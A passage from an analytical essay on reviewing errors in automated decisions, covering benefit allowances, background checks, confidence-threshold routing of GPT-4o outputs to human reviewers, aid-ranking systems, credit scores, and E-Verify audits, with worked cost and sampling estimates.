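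The agency can't tell from that ratio whether it should review more cases. Suppose 5 percent of the riskier half of allowances are wrong, and 0.5 percent of the safer half. Each wrong allowance costs $150,000 over a lifetime, and a $400 review catches 60 percent of them. Reviewing the riskier half saves $11.25 per dollar spent, while reviewing the safer half saves only $1.13. A few wrongful reversals, which take benefits from claimants who should have kept them, would wipe out that small gain. Savings estimates usually miss these errors because they count every reversal as a correction.

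Reviewing only allowances can also influence the first decision. A state examiner who knows that federal staff often check allowances, and seldom check refusals, has a reason to refuse a doubtful claim. The agency also samples refusals, and claimants can appeal them, but people too ill to appeal are at greater risk from a wrong refusal. An operator that checks for errors in one direction should therefore measure whether errors in the other direction increase.

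### Repairing the rule instead of the case

Targeted review has to keep catching the same kind of error unless somebody removes the cause. In 1974, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw proposed that benefit agencies use quality assurance to remove such causes. Agencies would examine samples of all their decisions, find out why errors occurred, and change the instructions or training that had produced them.

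The hiring case shows why this can be cheaper than review. Out of a million reports, 50,000 are negative, and 2,500 of those are wrong. If the company checks a random 400 negative reports against court files, at $50 each, it will find about 20 errors. Suppose 12 of those are false matches that a middle initial would have ruled out, so the company starts requiring the initial. If that removes 60 percent of all errors, it will prevent about 600 wrong rejections and save $1.54 million, as much as the targeted review saved at a cost of $250,000. The audit costs $20,000, but the company must also pay to collect initials and may lose some accurate matches.

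Targeted review would still be worth adding. About 2.1 percent of the remaining negative reports would be wrong, so a $5 review that caught 60 percent of those errors would be worth about $12.70. But the errors left after a better matching rule are probably harder to spot, and the review would cost more than it was worth if the catch rate fell below 24 percent.

Disputes can reveal a faulty rule sooner than a random sample can. If one data supplier provides 2 percent of the negative records but accounts for 30 percent of the successful disputes, the company should audit that supplier first. In the citizenship checks, dozens of Missouri clerks similarly reported mistakes, and the Department of Homeland Security had to correct information it had sent to at least five states. Unlike a voter, who sees only one letter, each clerk had a whole list of flagged voters and could see a pattern.

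But a company that fixed only the rules that led to disputes could leave the worst rule in place if that rule mainly affected people who never see their reports. Random audits include those people.

The Volokh Conspiracy points out that even large, well-funded agencies have little incentive to audit themselves, and that judges mostly handle cases one at a time. In later work that it cites, the researchers who tested review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals favour combining internal management with pressure from courts and from the people the agency serves.

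### Sending uncertain outputs to a person

Software that gives a confidence score with each output can apply Chow's reject option by sending every output below a set score to a person. This works only if the outputs with low scores are the ones most likely to be wrong.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The model sorted 1,200 questions from the British Parliament into 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared its answers with labels from human coders. She used eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning. Their accuracy was nearly the same, between 68.2 and 70.3 percent.

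The number of cases sent for review varied widely between versions of the instructions. With a threshold of 0.99, one version would have sent 0.9 percent of outputs to a person, and another would have sent 41 percent. At $5 a review, reviews for a million outputs would cost $45,000 with the first version and about $2 million with the second. The score compared with the threshold was the probability of a topic code at one point in the model's answer. When the model reasoned first, that point could come before its final answer. An operator could therefore change its review workload almost fiftyfold by changing the instructions, without making the system noticeably more accurate.

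Another common approach is to run several versions of a model and have a person review the outputs on which they disagree. In Yorke's test, the eight versions disagreed on about 24 percent of the questions. The standard version differed from the human label on about 365 questions, but on 191 of those all eight versions gave the same answer, so perfect reviewers of the disputed cases would have corrected less than half of its errors. Some of the human labels may be wrong, and newer models would give different figures. But versions of one model share its training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

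Yorke did not send any cases to actual reviewers, so the study cannot show how many errors they would have caught. It does suggest that an operator can test a threshold before relying on it by checking a random sample of outputs from each side and comparing the error rates. If outputs above the threshold are wrong nearly as often as those below it, the score is not worth using.

Some designs also limit what the software may do without a person. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for distributing humanitarian aid that ranks households and queues them for human review, but may never reject anyone. Nowak has so far trained it only on synthetic data. The rule prevents automatic refusals, which are easy to recognise as negative outputs. It protects people less well when money is short, because households at the end of the queue may get nothing although nobody has rejected them, and reviewers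 who start at the top may never reach them.

### Errors among the outputs waved through

A ranked queue is hard to review selectively because no clear line separates the negative outputs from the rest. Credit scores have the same problem. A score of 640 may be good enough for one lender and too low for another, and the bureau that releases it may not know which lender will refuse. If the bureau counted only scores below a cutoff as negative, it would miss people whose score fell from excellent to good and who now pay more interest. It could more easily review the entries that lowered the score, such as a debt in collection.

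Other systems clearly separate the outputs to review from the rest, but many harmful errors are among the outputs that nobody reviews. The evaluation of E-Verify that found authorised workers among the flagged cases also estimated that 4.1 percent of all initial responses were wrong. Wrongly flagged workers made up 0.7 percentage points, so the other 3.4 must have been unauthorised workers whom the system cleared, many of them probably using someone else's identity. An unauthorised worker has no reason to report such an error, and the employer may never notice it.

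The DHS Office of Inspector General (2021) found that E-Verify cleared about 280,000 noncitizens in fiscal year 2019 without using its photo check to confirm their identities. Reviewing more of the flagged cases would not have found any of these results that were wrong.

Whether these omissions matter depends on the purpose of the check. A background check that misses an old conviction does the applicant no harm, though an employer hiring for a school may care a great deal. In aid programmes, an omission harms the person left out. Nowak cites an evaluation of a programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find the poorest households and missed 53 percent of those eligible. Reviewing only the selected households could have removed some that were not poor, but could not have found any that the programme had missed.

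Random checks of cleared outputs can show how often the system wrongly clears someone. If 3.4 percent of E-Verify's responses do so, auditors would find about ten in a sample of 300 cleared cases, provided they used evidence such as photographs instead of the same databases. If they find none, the operator can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, which could still mean 430,000 errors among 43 million cleared cases. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 error-free checks, which would cost $150,000 at $50 each.
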